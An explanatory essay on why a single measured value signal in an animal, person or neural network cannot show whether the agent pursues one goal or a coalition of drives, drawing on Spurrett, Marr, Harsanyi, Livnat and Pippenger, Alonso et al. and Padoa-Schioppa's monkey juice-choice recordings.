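# Why a measured scalar value signal does not settle whether an agent has one goal or many

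## What a value signal is and what "one goal" can mean

Brains and artificial neural networks contain signals that track, as a single number, how good an option is for the agent. Some readers conclude from such a signal that the agent pursues a single goal.

A single measured value signal does not show that an agent has only one goal. The signal can be the sum of several drives, such as hunger and thirst, neither of which exists for the sake of the other. Separate evaluators can also send their scores to the one place where the agent decides what to do. Neuroscientists, economists, biologists and philosophers have all argued over whether choosing requires a single scale of value, and much of the disagreement arises because they use the same few words for different things.

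In this literature, an agent is anything that selects actions, such as a rat, a shopper or a chess program. A *scalar value signal* is a measured quantity that a single number can express and that varies with how good an option is for the agent. An *evaluator* is a part of the agent that scores options by one standard. The *comparator* is the stage at which the agent uses the scores to select one option. If an option has several scores, a *combination rule* turns them into one, for example by adding them or taking the largest.

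A *drive* is an evaluator with its own target, such as hunger or thirst, and it pushes towards that target whether or not reaching it serves a further goal. Older psychology used the word more loosely. Young and Brown, in *Drives*, describe physiological drives as persisting bodily motivations that arouse, sustain and regulate behaviour, such as hunger, thirst and the urge to sleep. That usage leaves open the question here, which is whether the drives serve some further goal. A *single-goal agent* values everything else only as a means to one target. A *coalition of drives* is several drives that share control of one body or output, each of which would lead to different choices if it had sole control.

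### Marr's three levels

Much of the trouble comes from counting goals at one level of description and reporting the result at another. The vision scientist David Marr (1982) gave the standard account of such levels. He separated three questions about any machine that processes information: what it computes and why, what procedure it uses, and what physical parts carry out that procedure. His example is a supermarket cash register. It computes addition because the rules shoppers find appropriate for combining prices turn out to define addition. Its procedure is to add the rightmost digits first and carry. Its parts may be gears or circuits, and a child with a pencil can follow the same procedure.

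If a shopper sorts goods into two piles and pays for each pile separately, the total bill should not change. Similarly, when a value signal is a sum, grouping its parts differently leaves the total the same. Someone who sees only the total therefore can't tell whether it came from one goal or several.

Whether a system counts as "one" or "many" can depend on the level at which it is described. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) concerns small networks that learn addition on a clock face, where nine plus five makes two. Earlier analyses had disagreed about whether such networks all learn the same solution. The paper attributes the disagreement to a confusion of levels, since the circuits differ from network to network but share a single, more abstract solution. Conversely, a single computer processor can alternate between two unrelated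 jobs, such as running a spreadsheet and a burglar alarm.

Marr urged "extreme caution in making inferences from neurophysiological findings" about the procedures a brain uses. He thought behavioural experiments revealed more about the procedure, because different procedures tend to fail in different ways when an experimenter pushes them to their limits or withholds information they need. A recorded value signal is a finding about physical parts, while "this animal has one goal" is a claim about what the animal computes and why. The recording alone does not identify the procedure that connects the two.

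Levels of analysis are a tool, and people have drawn them differently. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that neural networks blur the line between procedure and physical realisation, so an explanation of how one works may have to cover both. This makes it harder to say which level a given signal belongs to, but it doesn't help us recover the number of goals from a single total.

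### Proximal and ultimate currencies

A *common currency* is a single scale on which an agent compares unlike options, such as food, money and safety. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2019) said that whether an agent needs one depends on what the terms mean. He was replying to David Spurrett, who had done most of the work of clarifying those terms.

In *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims*, Spurrett (2014) distinguishes two kinds of currency. An *ultimate currency* describes the pattern in an agent's choices. It is any single ranking of options that is at least roughly consistent with the agent's behaviour. Biologists favour rankings by contribution to fitness, and economists favour rankings by the preferences that choices reveal. A *proximal currency* is part of the process that produces the choices. It is a set of internal states that carry information about value,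 and the process must use that information.

In many bird species, the number of eggs in a clutch is close to the number that would maximise the parents' lifetime reproduction, allowing for the trade-off between this year's chicks and later ones. Clutch size therefore fits an ultimate currency very well, but there is little reason to think that a bird scores possible clutch sizes, or that an experimenter could change the number by rewarding it. A conventional chess program, by contrast, clearly has a proximal currency, because it generates positions it could reach, assigns a value to each, and uses those values to pick its move.

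Even where a proximal currency exists, we still have to establish what it measures. Researchers have proposed pleasure, reward, utility and fitness, but a choice can promote one of these without promoting another. People prefer sex with contraceptives, which does not promote fitness, and climb mountains despite considerable pain. Spurrett concludes that at most one of the current proposals can be right.

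He finds three arguments for believing in a proximal currency at all, and notes that all three are contested.

One argument for a common scale of value starts from orderly behaviour. In *On the neural computation of utility*, Shizgal and Conover (1996) worked with rats that chose between tastes, such as sugar solution, and electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, a region where stimulation is rewarding. The two rewards competed with each other, and a bundle of both was worth roughly the sum of its parts. They argued that for choice to be this orderly, all the competing rewards "must be represented on a single, common dimension". Spurrett (2009), in *Need there be a common currency for decision-making?*, reconstructed this kind of argument and found that its strong form, which claims that a common dimension is necessary, does not survive criticism.

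His favourite counterexample is a giant sea slug, *Pleurobranchaea*. It eats nearly any animal matter it runs into, including other slugs and their eggs, but it does not eat its own eggs while laying them. During laying, the slug releases a hormone that inhibits movement of the mouth, so laying switches off eating. An observer could describe this orderly behaviour as a sensible preference for offspring over food, but nothing in the slug assigns a low score to eating its own eggs.

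The slug is a counterexample to the "must", but the rats are still decent evidence for a common scale. An override is all or nothing, so an agent that runs on overrides cannot give up a little of one good for a lot of another. Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, treats the ability to make such trades as the main advantage of representing values, because a fixed hierarchy misses every gain that depends on a trade. An animal that trades smoothly has an *exchange rate*, the amount of one good it gives up for a unit of another, and a common scale explains an exchange rate more easily than a hierarchy of overrides does. The rats' trades are not evidence for a common goal, though. In the same experiments, depriving the rats of sodium or letting an energy-rich solution build up in the gut changed the worth of the tastes but left the worth of the stimulation much as it was, so the inputs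 to the scale could change separately.

A different argument starts from the fact that an animal has one mouth and one set of legs, so competing commands have to converge before they reach the muscles. The psychiatrist George Ainslie, whom Spurrett quotes on the blog where he first posted *Philosophers should be interested in ‘common currency’ claims* (2013), infers that behaviours which can replace one another need "a means of comparing them along a common dimension". The physiologist Charles Sherrington had described this convergence in 1906 and called it the final common path, but in his account one reflex takes control of the muscles there, and the competing reflexes are not added up. The bottleneck limits how many actions the animal performs at once, but not how many evaluators feed into it.

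The remaining argument is that neuroscientists have already observed a proximal currency, for example in monkeys whose neural activity before an eye movement varies with the reward the movement is likely to bring. Whether they have observed one is still disputed. Spurrett takes the moderate view that there is no general proof that agents need a common currency, but that humans happen to have approximately one some of the time. Even if he is right, or too cautious, all three arguments are for a common scale, which is only one of the things people mean by "one goal".

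### Three claims inside "one goal"

The phrase "one goal" runs together a claim about ranking (the agent's choices fit one consistent ordering of options), a claim about scale (the agent scores options internally on one dimension), and a claim about the target (the agent values everything else as a means to one end). It is easy to move from one claim to the next without noticing. Shizgal (1997), in *Neural basis of utility estimation*, defines an option's utility by the fact that the animal consistently chooses it, then adds that, insofar as choice is adaptive, utilities can be thought of as the animal's estimates of contribution to fitness. Without that condition, the passage would go from a pattern in choices, through an internal estimate, to a single purpose.

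Each of the three claims can be true while the other two are false.

An animal can rank its options without computing their values. The philosopher Kim Sterelny proposed that many animals manage with a built-in motivational hierarchy, an idea Spurrett (2015) discusses in *The Natural History of Desire*. An animal with such a hierarchy might flee before it drinks and drink before it eats, whatever the amounts on offer. A few inhibitory connections between drives are enough to make its choices consistent, and safety, water and food need not be means to anything else. Philosophers call this pattern, in which any amount of one good outranks any amount of another, trumping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* lists it as one of the ways values can lack a common measure, even though it is always clear which option ranks higher.

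An agent can score every reward on one internal scale and still lack a consistent ranking. Suppose it discounts delayed rewards hyperbolically, valuing them roughly in inverse proportion to the wait, so that a reward's value is its amount divided by one plus the delay in days. Five pellets today are worth 5 and ten pellets in three days are worth 2.5, so the agent takes the five. Ten days earlier, the same two meals were worth about 0.45 and 0.71, and it would have chosen the ten. Its preference reverses although only the date has changed. Economists regard such an agent as inconsistent and open to exploitation by anyone who trades with it at the right moments. Spurrett observes that to a behavioural psychologist its choices are consistently reward-seeking. If the agent scores food and drink each for its own sake, it also has no single target, even though it scores both on one scale.

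An agent can have a single goal with neither a ranking nor a scale. Suppose a castaway wants only to be rescued, and cares about water and shelter purely as means to that. When she compares two campsites, her rule of thumb is to take the one nearer the stream, unless the two walks differ by less than eight minutes, in which case she takes the one with the better view of passing ships. Site A is at the stream and has a poor view, site B is five minutes away with a fair view, and site C is ten minutes away with the best view. She chooses B over A and C over B for the view, but A over C for the water. Rescue is her only goal throughout, even though her choices form a cycle and she never gives any site a score.

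Having a single value does not guarantee that an agent can score its options, even if a score might help it do better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Ruth Chang builds on John Stuart Mill to argue that one value can have both qualitative and quantitative aspects. Two things can then be impossible to rank even by that value alone.

"Many" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a score has many ingredients, even if they all serve one goal. Chess programs, for example, have traditionally added up points for pieces, mobility and king safety, and each ingredient is there because it helps to predict a win. A programmer who found that one of them had stopped predicting wins would delete it.

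A single value signal can also be the sum of many drives. Hunger and thirst, as drives, each have a target, and the animal does not check against any further result whether either is still worth having. The sum of two drives has the same form as the sum of two ingredients of one goal, so the form does not show whether the terms serve a further result.

"Many goals" can also mean many parts that each learn and choose. Each part keeps its own record of what has worked, revises it based on its own rewards, and could run the body unaided. This is a stronger claim than "many drives", because a drive may be a fixed formula that learns nothing. Biology offers some reason to take conflict inside one body seriously. Sterelny's case for simple drives assumes that the parts of an organism share their interests. Spurrett objects in *The Descent of Preferences* that the genes of a single individual do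 not have precisely the same interests, and that any organism of some size is also a habitat for others. But conflicting interests among genes do not show that the brain contains rival learners, which one would have to find separately.

### Four designs for a hungry and thirsty animal

An example makes the distinctions easier to follow. An animal is short of both food and water. There are dry seeds on one side of it and a pool on the other, and it sometimes finds a juicy fruit that would help with both needs. Here are four ways to build the part of the animal that chooses.

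(a) The animal has one target, survival. A single evaluator predicts how much each option would improve the animal's chances of staying alive. Food and water count only for their predicted effect on survival. The animal still needs internal gauges of its energy and fluids to predict survival, but the gauges only supply information and have no targets of their own.

(b) Hunger scores each option by its food, thirst scores each by its water, and the animal takes the option with the highest total. The fruit gets points from both drives, so it can beat both the seeds and the pool without having the most food or the most water. Natural selection may well have produced this arrangement because it kept the animal's ancestors alive. In Spurrett's terms, survival would then be an ultimate currency, one that describes the pattern even though no part of the animal scores options by it.

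(c) Hunger and thirst score the options as before, but the largest single score decides, without any adding. If the animal is a little more thirsty than hungry, it goes to the pool, even though the fruit is both food and drink. This is close to Sherrington's final common path. Sterelny held that drives have to settle conflicts in this winner-take-all way. Spurrett replies that Sterelny gives very little reason for this, and design (b) shows an alternative.

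(d) The animal compares the options one attribute at a time and never computes a total for either. It might find the attribute on which the two differ most and choose the option that is better on it, much as the castaway did with her campsites. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* argues that human choice works without any universal scale of value. It proposes that people compare options only by some more specific value, which their goals or current state may supply. If so, an experiment limited to one kind of choice could find a tidy scale every time without giving any reason to expect the same scale in the next experiment.

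A scalar is available to a recording in all four designs, though it is not the same scalar.

| Design | Before the comparator | At the comparator |
|---|---|---|
| (a) One target, survival | Gauges of energy and fluids; predicted survival for each option | The difference in predicted survival |
| (b) Scores added | A hunger score and a thirst score for each option; their total | The difference between totals |
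| (c) Largest score decides | A hunger score and a thirst score for each option | The largest score, or its lead over the runner-up |
| (d) Attribute by attribute | Differences in food, in water, in distance; no total for any option | The lead of one option on the attribute in use |

A recording made close enough to the final choice will find one number in every row, because an agent with one body and two options must end up favouring one option by some amount, and that amount is a scalar whatever produced it. Recording further upstream helps to separate (d), which has no totals, from (a) and (b), which have them. It helps less in telling (a) from (b), because both contain one signal that follows the need for food and another that follows the need for water. These signals are gauges in (a) and drives in (b), and the difference shows only when a drive's target no longer matches the need. Spurrett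 mentions that laboratory animals will work for sweeteners that do not nourish them. An animal with a hunger drive aimed at sweetness would do this, but so would a survival-seeking animal that took sweetness for a sign of food. To decide between them, an experimenter would have to give the animal the chance to learn that the sweetener is useless, and then see whether it stops working for it.

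## Mathematics: how different sets of goals give the same total

Part of the difficulty in telling a survival-seeking animal from one with separate drives is plain arithmetic. Suppose that each drive i gives an option x a score u_i(x), and that the animal multiplies each score by a weight w_i(s). The weight depends on the animal's internal state s, such as how empty its stomach is or how salty its blood. If the animal then adds up the results, the value of the option is

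V(x) = Σ w_i(s)·u_i(x)

where Σ means "add up over all the drives". The most that a value signal can give an experimenter is V(x). With two drives, a reading of 5 is one equation in four unknowns (two scores and two weights), and infinitely many combinations satisfy it. Scores of 8 and 2 with both weights at 0.5 will do. So will a score of 10 from hunger with a weight of 0.5, and nothing at all from thirst.

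Extra readings narrow the possibilities. An experimenter who controls what is on offer can measure the food and water in each option, use those amounts as the scores, and treat only the weights as unknown. Readings for two options are then enough to find the two weights, unless both options contain food and water in the same proportions. If the second option is a double helping of the first, for example, the second equation repeats the first. The weights depend on the units used to measure food and water, so a bigger weight on food does not by itself mean that food matters more to the animal.

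The experimenter learns from this how much a unit of food adds to the value signal, but not why. A weight of 0.5 on food could be the strength of a hunger drive, or the amount of some further good that the animal expects to get from each unit of food.

### Berries and a pool

Suppose an animal can visit a berry patch with 8 units of food and 2 of water, a pool with no food and 10 units of water, or a site with both the berries and the pool, which has 8 units of food and 12 of water. Food and water each have a weight of 0.5.

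If the agent adds its weighted hunger and thirst scores, the berries are worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, the pool is worth 5 and the combined site is worth 10. If it uses only the larger weighted score, the berries are worth 4 (from hunger), the pool 5 (from thirst) and the combined site 6 (from thirst).

The animal could instead have a single goal, hours survived, in place of the two drives. It would then value food and water only because it expects each unit of either to keep it alive for another half hour.

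| Option | Food, water | Drives added | Largest score | Hours survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berries | 8, 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Pool | 0, 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Combined site | 8, 12 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

The reading at the combined site shows whether the animal adds the values or takes the largest. An experimenter who doesn't know the weights can work them out from the first two readings by assuming that the animal adds. The pool gives 10w = 5, so the weight for water is 0.5, and the berries give a weight of 0.5 for food. The combined site should therefore read 10, and if it reads 6, the assumption was wrong. But the same procedure works just as well on the animal that wants only to survive. It again gives two weights of 0.5 and correctly predicts 10, though the weights are now in hours per unit.

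Changing the animal's state does not show whether it has one goal or two. If an animal with two drives drinks until the weight on water falls to 0.1, the berries are worth 4.2, the pool 1 and the combined site 5.2. An animal that cares only about survival, and has just drunk its fill, might expect another unit of water to add only a tenth of an hour to its life, which gives the same three numbers. More generally, for any set of added drives, a single-goal animal could have the same reading for every option in every state if it predicted exactly Σ w_i(s)·u_i(x) hours of survival. Its predictions may be false, but a signal that tracks predictions would look the same either way.

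In biology, a unified party and a divided one can arrive at the same total. In *Does Intragenomic conflict predict Intrapersonal Conflict?*, Spurrett uses an example from the biologist David Haig to explain how genes inside one body can have different interests. Bob has a half-sibling, Maddy, through his mother. A gene that Bob inherited from his mother has one chance in two of being in Maddy, so it gains when Bob helps her if the benefit to her, B, is more than twice the cost to him, C. A gene from his father is not in Maddy and never gains from his help. Genes whose effects do not depend on which parent they came from have one chance in four of being in Maddy, so they gain when B exceeds 4C.

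Suppose instead that the two sets of genes do conflict, and that Bob's behaviour is an equal compromise between them. Half of (B/2 − C) plus half of (0 − C) is B/4 − C, which is positive exactly when B exceeds 4C. Bob helps Maddy on the same occasions whether his genes agree or conflict. Spurrett argues that conflict within the genome should not lead us to expect a person to behave inconsistently. The sum gives one reason to agree, since a compromise with fixed weights is consistent. But he thinks such conflict could turn some of the brain's subsystems into proxies for one set of genes or the other.

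### Signals with a ceiling

We have assumed so far that the signal equals the value. In a real recording, the signal is at best a proxy for value, which weakens even the test that distinguishes adding values from taking the largest one.

A neuron can fire only so fast, so its response to value must level off. Suppose an animal adds its scores for food and water, giving true values of 5, 5 and 10, but the recorded signal is 7.5V/(V + 2.5), which never reaches 7.5. The readings are then 5, 5 and 6. A second animal values each option by its largest score, with a weight of 0.625 on food and 0.5 on water. If its signal has no ceiling, its readings are also 5, 5 and 6. Someone who knew neither the weights nor the shape of the curve could not use these readings to tell the two animals apart.

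An uncalibrated signal causes the same problem even if it has no ceiling. If we know only that more value means more signal, we can conclude the same thing from readings of 5, 5 and 10 as from readings of 5, 5 and 6, which is that the combined site has more value than the other two and those two are equal.

A better test for such cases is to remove the water from the berries. In the animal that goes by the largest score, hunger was already setting the value of the berries, so the reading should not change. In the animal that adds, the value drops from 5 to 4. Any signal that rises with value, however unevenly, will also drop, but the drop may be small. On the curve above, the reading falls only from 5 to about 4.6. Glimcher (2022), in *Efficiently irrational*, argues that brains represent value with limited precision because precision takes energy, so an experimenter may need many repetitions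 to detect a change of that size. Even a clear result would identify only the combination rule.

### The objection that several drives are one utility function

Someone might reply that the tie between added drives and a single goal is no puzzle, because there was never a difference to find. Laid out premise by premise, the argument goes like this:

1. If the weights never change, V assigns one fixed number to each option, and the animal takes the option with the highest number. Economists call such an assignment a utility function.
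2. If the weights do change with the animal's internal state, we can count the state as part of the outcome. "Berries while thirsty" and "berries after a long drink" become two different outcomes, each with its own fixed number, and one function again covers every choice.
3. To have a goal is just to choose as though one were maximising some function.
4. So an animal with several drives has one goal, and calling it a coalition adds nothing.

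The first two premises are hard to fault, and they also apply when goals are combined in ways other than addition. The computer scientist Humphrys describes a simulated creature in which several agents compete for control and the one with the highest score picks the action. An agent called "Food" tends to win when the creature is not carrying food, and one called "Hide" tends to win when it is. The creature as a whole forages well, and we could write down a single function that its choices maximise, if we counted "carrying food" as part of the outcome.

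A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 gives the objection more support. Harsanyi was writing about a society and its members, but the mathematics applies equally to an animal and its drives. The theorem assumes that the group and each of its members rank gambles by expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. It also assumes that they all use the same probabilities, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. If the group also prefers one gamble to another whenever at least one member does and none prefers the other, the weights can all be positive. The theorem therefore implies that a coalition that is consistent and respects unanimity maximises a single weighted sum.

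However, the theorem's second condition assumes that the group already has a single consistent ranking of gambles, so the theorem describes the form that such a ranking must take but gives no reason to expect one. Some coalitions also fail the third condition. For example, one gamble might be a coin toss between a meal that scores 10 for hunger and 0 for thirst, and a drink that scores 0 for hunger and 10 for thirst. Another might be a toss between getting both and getting neither. Each gamble averages 5 for hunger and 5 for thirst, so each drive is indifferent. An animal that adds the scores is indifferent too, because both gambles average 10. But an animal that goes by the largest score in each outcome always gets 10 from the first gamble and averages 5 from the second, so it prefers the first, although neither of its drives does. This animal still has a utility function, as premise 1 requires,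 but that function is not a weighted sum of its drives' utilities.

Financial markets are a harder case for the objection. *Why Subagents?* points out that a market of traders who each maximise a utility function does not, in general, have a utility function itself. Trading moves wealth between the traders, and if it ends up in different hands, the market as a whole will hold different assets even when the final prices are the same. *Why Not Subagents?* restates the argument that such a market cannot be exploited but does not behave like a single maximiser, because its preferences depend on its history.

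A defender of the objection can appeal to premise 2 again and make the distribution of wealth part of the outcome. As *Why Subagents?* allows, we can always add some hidden state to account for this sort of dependence on the past. But the same move works for anything. If we can put whatever we like into the outcome, we can give a tossed coin a utility function by assigning 1 to each toss landing the way it did and 0 to its landing the other way. By premise 3, the coin then has a goal, so this test cannot be what anyone meant by asking whether an animal has one goal or several.

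Treating the animal's state as part of the outcome also introduces a quantity that choices between meals cannot reveal. Suppose the weight on food is 0.9 when the animal is famished and 0.1 when it is full, so that the berries' food is worth 7.2 in the first state and 0.8 in the second. Taken literally as a utility function over outcomes, this makes being famished with berries much better than being full with berries, and an animal that could choose its own state would starve itself before every meal. Subtracting an amount for the misery of being famished can correct this. But that amount is the same for every option the animal has while famished, so it doesn't affect which one the animal chooses. To measure it, an experimenter would have to let the animal choose how hungry to be later. The single function in premise 2 is therefore partly a guess, even when the experimenter knows everything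 the animal would choose in each state.

### Removing, misinforming or retraining a part

The third premise is the one to reject. Two arrangements of goals that produce the same numbers today can produce different numbers after someone interferes with them, so it means something to ask whether an agent has one goal or several.

An experimenter can try to tell the two animals apart by removing a part. If thirst is disabled in the animal with two drives, the pool is worth nothing to it and the combined site is worth 4. In the animal that wants only to survive, the corresponding part is a gauge of its fluids. Without the gauge, it no longer knows how thirsty it is, but it still wants to live and may still expect water to help. A sensible animal would assume an average need and keep drinking. The test is more informative if the animal goes on valuing water, because this shows that something other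 than the missing part was giving water its value. If the animal stops, it may have lost a drive, or it may have wanted only to survive but been too simple to manage without the gauge.

The second kind of interference is false information. If the animal is led to believe that the pool will kill it, the survival-seeker's value for the pool immediately falls below zero, because the water was only a means to survival. The thirst drive's value for the pool stays at 5. But a real animal might have a third drive, such as fear of poison, that outweighs thirst, and its total would fall too. A convincing test would need threats to survival that no existing drive responds to.

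Retraining can also distinguish the accounts. If training changes the survival-seeker's goal from hours lived to offspring raised, its scores for food and water should both change, even though it has learned nothing new about either. If the agent has separate drives, retraining hunger should leave the score for water unchanged.

Human organisations show the same pattern. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) gives the example of two people who each have a 50% chance of approving a project. If the organisation needs both to agree, it approves only 25% of projects. An organisation run by one director who approves a quarter of projects would have the same record. But if one person leaves each organisation, the first one's approval rate rises to 50%, while the second can no longer approve any projects. The paper also offers a method for deriving an organisation's utility function from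 its members' preferences and the rule that combines them. So an organisation can be described by a single utility function while its members still disagree, and predicting the effect of a resignation requires knowing about the members.

An account of the parts helped to predict the utility function after the interference, while the old utility function did not. This holds even though the interference may, as an objector can say, have created a new agent with a new utility function.

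### How a single purpose can produce conflicting parts

Livnat and Pippenger (2006), in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, proved mathematically that, under natural physiological limits, the best possible decision-making system for a single purpose can contain "selfish" agents in conflict with one another. They began from the puzzle that internal conflict looks like a handicap compared with a seamless way of deciding. Their result means that conflict can arise inside a collective even though natural selection acts only on the collective. Conflict between an animal's parts is therefore not enough to show that evolution shaped the animal for several purposes, or shaped it poorly for one.

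A rough count, much simpler than their analysis, shows how a limit on resources can have this effect. Suppose a brain is designed only for survival and has room for 500 stored numbers. There are ten possible levels of hunger and ten of thirst, and an option can contain any of ten amounts of food and ten of water. A table that lists expected survival for every combination needs 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 entries, far more than the brain can hold. But a table that scores food at each level of hunger needs only 100, and so does one that scores water at each level of thirst, so the two fit easily. If food and water contribute to survival separately, the sum of the two small tables ranks every option exactly as the big table would, and no design could choose better. Yet the two tables can conflict in the same sense as the drives in a coalition, because each would sometimes choose differently on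 its own.

Yet the two tables conflict, because the animal would go to the berries if only the first controlled it and to the pool if only the second did. Neither table contains an entry for survival.

A single-goal animal could use the same two tables as a shortcut, but it would also need machinery to check them against survival and correct them. That machinery also takes up room, so if room is limited enough, the animal does better without it. It then has only hunger and thirst, and survival is only an ultimate currency.

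The shortcut causes errors when food and water interact. If dry seeds use up water in digestion, for example, the two small tables leave this out, so a thirsty animal will overrate seeds every time it meets them. Livnat and Pippenger (2008), in *Systematic mistakes are likely in bounded optimal decision-making systems*, studied errors of this kind, which recur predictably in the same organism and do not come from uncertainty or missing information. They showed that for almost all behavioural tasks, and for a wide range of limits on a decision-making network's complexity, the best possible network within those limits makes systematic mistakes. This makes it hard to count an animal's goals by looking for errors, because an animal that regularly gives up some survival for a bit more food may have a separate drive for food, or it may be the best survival-seeker its brain has room for.

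Harmful mutations, like limited room, can favour internal conflict. *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures* (Bisin and Iantchev, 2010) compares two designs as these mutations build up. In the unitary design, every part connects to every other, so each mutation affects what the animal does. In the modular design, two modules independently recommend actions, and a third carries out whichever is closer to its own reference action. Suppose the three modules have picked up three, one and two harmful mutations. The unitary design suffers from all six, but the modular design suffers from at most three, the number in its worst-hit module, because the third module can carry out a sound recommendation instead of a damaged one. Bisin and Iantchev prove that in a stable environment a population with the modular design grows strictly faster in the long run, even without any saving in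 energy. When the environment fluctuates, the result holds only if the modular design can distinguish conditions precisely enough.

In the stable case, much of the population ends up with advisers that disagree, but the disagreement changes behaviour in only a trivial fraction of individuals. The conflict is also milder than that between hunger and thirst, since both advisers began with the same correct recommendation and mutation later damaged one of them. Conflicting recommendations inside an animal can therefore be attempts at the same goal.

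### A coordinator that does not know what its systems need

Economists have also modelled the brain as something like a firm. *Resource allocation in the brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2014) models a person performing three tasks at once. A different brain system handles each task, and a coordinator divides a fixed supply of resources between the systems. Each system's performance depends only on its own task. The coordinator maximises the sum of the three performances, so it has one scalar objective of the kind V describes.

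Alonso and colleagues set out the formulas in a 2011 working paper. If a task needs θ units of resources and its system gets x, performance is −(x − θ)²/β. Performance is zero when the system gets exactly what it needs, and it falls as the shortfall grows. A smaller β means that the same shortfall lowers performance more, so 1/β acts as the weight on that task. When the coordinator knows every system's needs, it does best by dividing the shortage in proportion to β. Suppose the needs are 3, 6 and 9, the supply is 12 and β is the same for all three. The total shortage is 6, so each system gets 2 less than it needs, and they receive 1, 4 and 7.

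A problem arises when the coordinator has to rely on the systems for this information. Brain areas have limited connections, so in the model the coordinator cannot observe the needs of two of the systems. If it applied the same formula to whatever they requested, a system could get more by exaggerating. Suppose the system that needs 6 requests 9. The apparent shortage rises to 9, each system receives 3 less than it requested, and the exaggerator gets the full 6 it needed. The others receive 0 and 6.

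Alonso and colleagues prove that a cap is the best remedy among rules under which accurate requests are always in a system's interest and no change would suit everyone better. Each of the two systems gets what it requests up to a limit, which falls as the other system's request rises. A system gains nothing by exaggerating, because any extra resources it gets below the cap are ones it can't use, and it gets no extra at the cap. Each system also has a guaranteed minimum, and can get more only if another system leaves part of its own minimum unused. A simple procedure implements this rule. Systems draw on an initial supply, and the coordinator decides whether to top up those that run out. The systems need no information about whether the others exist.

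The two versions of the coordinator have the same objective but produce different behaviour. When the coordinator has full knowledge, a shortage hurts every task a little. When the tasks' needs are hidden from it, the person does easy tasks perfectly and hard ones badly. Alonso and colleagues report that this pattern fits the results of experiments on people doing two tasks at once. The fit isn't decisive, because a single planner with full knowledge would also finish the easy tasks first if half-finished tasks were worth nothing. Liu et al. (2025) apply a similar arrangement to the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait for two. In their model, a central executive divides resources between a "hot" self that responds to the immediate treat and a "cold" self that takes the longer view.

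How well the model describes an actual brain depends on whether the brain has a coordinator and whether its systems are rivals. As evidence for a coordinator, Alonso and colleagues cite brain-imaging studies in which parts of the lateral prefrontal cortex became more active when people did two tasks at once than when they did them in turn. They acknowledge that the coordinator may be spread over several regions, that activity alone cannot establish what a region does, and that one of the studies found no such increase. As evidence for rivalry, they cite experiments in which people doing two tasks at once reacted more slowly and made more errors, which suggests that the tasks compete for attention. They also refer to physiological and evolutionary arguments that brain systems compete for resources, and they reason that, because neurons respond only to particular features, a system "cares exclusively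 about transmitting information to perform its own task". The slower reactions and extra errors are good evidence that the tasks draw on a limited resource, but a single planner dividing up that resource would produce them too. Responding only to particular features doesn't make systems rivals either, just as a car's fuel gauge responds only to fuel without competing with the speedometer. Showing that two brain systems are rivals would require evidence that each takes more when it can, at the other's expense.

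## Brain recordings that found one value signal

Neuroscientists have found brain activity in monkeys and people that tracks how much an individual wants an option, even when the options differ in kind. In at least one case, researchers have used such a signal to argue against separate, competing systems in the brain.

### Monkeys choosing between juices

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value*, recorded from neurons in a brain region just above the eyes while monkeys chose between different juices in varying amounts. They inferred what each offer was worth to a monkey from its choices. If a monkey picks one drop of grape juice over two drops of apple, picks four drops of apple over one of grape, and wavers between three of apple and one of grape, then one drop of grape is worth three of apple, and every offer can be valued in drops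 of apple. They could then look for neurons whose firing varied with those values.

*Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* describes three groups of neurons found in experiments of this kind. *Offer value* cells follow the value of one juice. A grape cell encodes one, two and three drops of grape as 3, 6 and 9, and is unaffected by the apple. *Chosen value* cells follow the value of whatever the monkey takes, so they respond equally to one drop of grape and three of apple. *Chosen juice* cells follow which juice the monkey takes, regardless of the amount. In slides from a talk, Padoa-Schioppa (2010) labels what these cells encode as "taste". His laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis reports that many later studies replicated the findings and that other brain regions also contain value signals.

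Only the chosen value cells each represent the value of both juices on one scale, and their activity depends on which juice the monkey has picked. The offer value cells, which probably provide the main input to the decision, each encode the value of one juice. So even in the experiment that did most to establish a neural value signal, that signal was one of several things the region encoded.

Testing animals with juices could not have shown whether they had one goal or several. Both juices are drinks, and a single thirst drive with a liking for sweetness could explain the value of each. An animal that wanted only to survive could have the same three groups of cells, and so could an animal with separate drives for fluid and sugar.

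Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2008), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex*, then tested whether the signal for a juice depends on what else is on offer. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) explains the result with a restaurant menu: some neurons respond to steak the same way whether the other dish is salmon or lobster. This matters because an animal that gives each option a fixed number, and always takes the larger number, cannot prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, since A's number would then have to be larger than itself. The finding is therefore evidence for a scale, and against the idea that the monkeys compared juices one attribute at a time, as the castaway compared her campsites. It doesn't bear on whether the monkeys valued the juices for the sake of anything further.

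The scale also stretches. Padoa-Schioppa's slides give the response of a value cell as

response = c₀ + Δ × V/ΔV

where c₀ is the cell's baseline firing, Δ is how far its firing can rise above that, V is the value of the offer and ΔV is the range of values currently available. The slides support this with 937 offer value responses and 817 chosen value responses from a study he published in 2009. Take a cell with a baseline of 5 spikes a second and a Δ of 20. If values range from 0 to 4, an offer worth 2 produces 15 spikes a second. If they range from 0 to 10, the same offer produces 9.

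If downstream neurons did not correct for this rescaling of firing rates, choices would be biased whenever one juice had a wider range than the other. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation* reports that changing the range did not change the animals' preferences, and concludes that the decision circuit makes this correction. An experimenter has to make it too, because equal firing rates in two sessions can represent different values.

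### Scanning people as they value different goods

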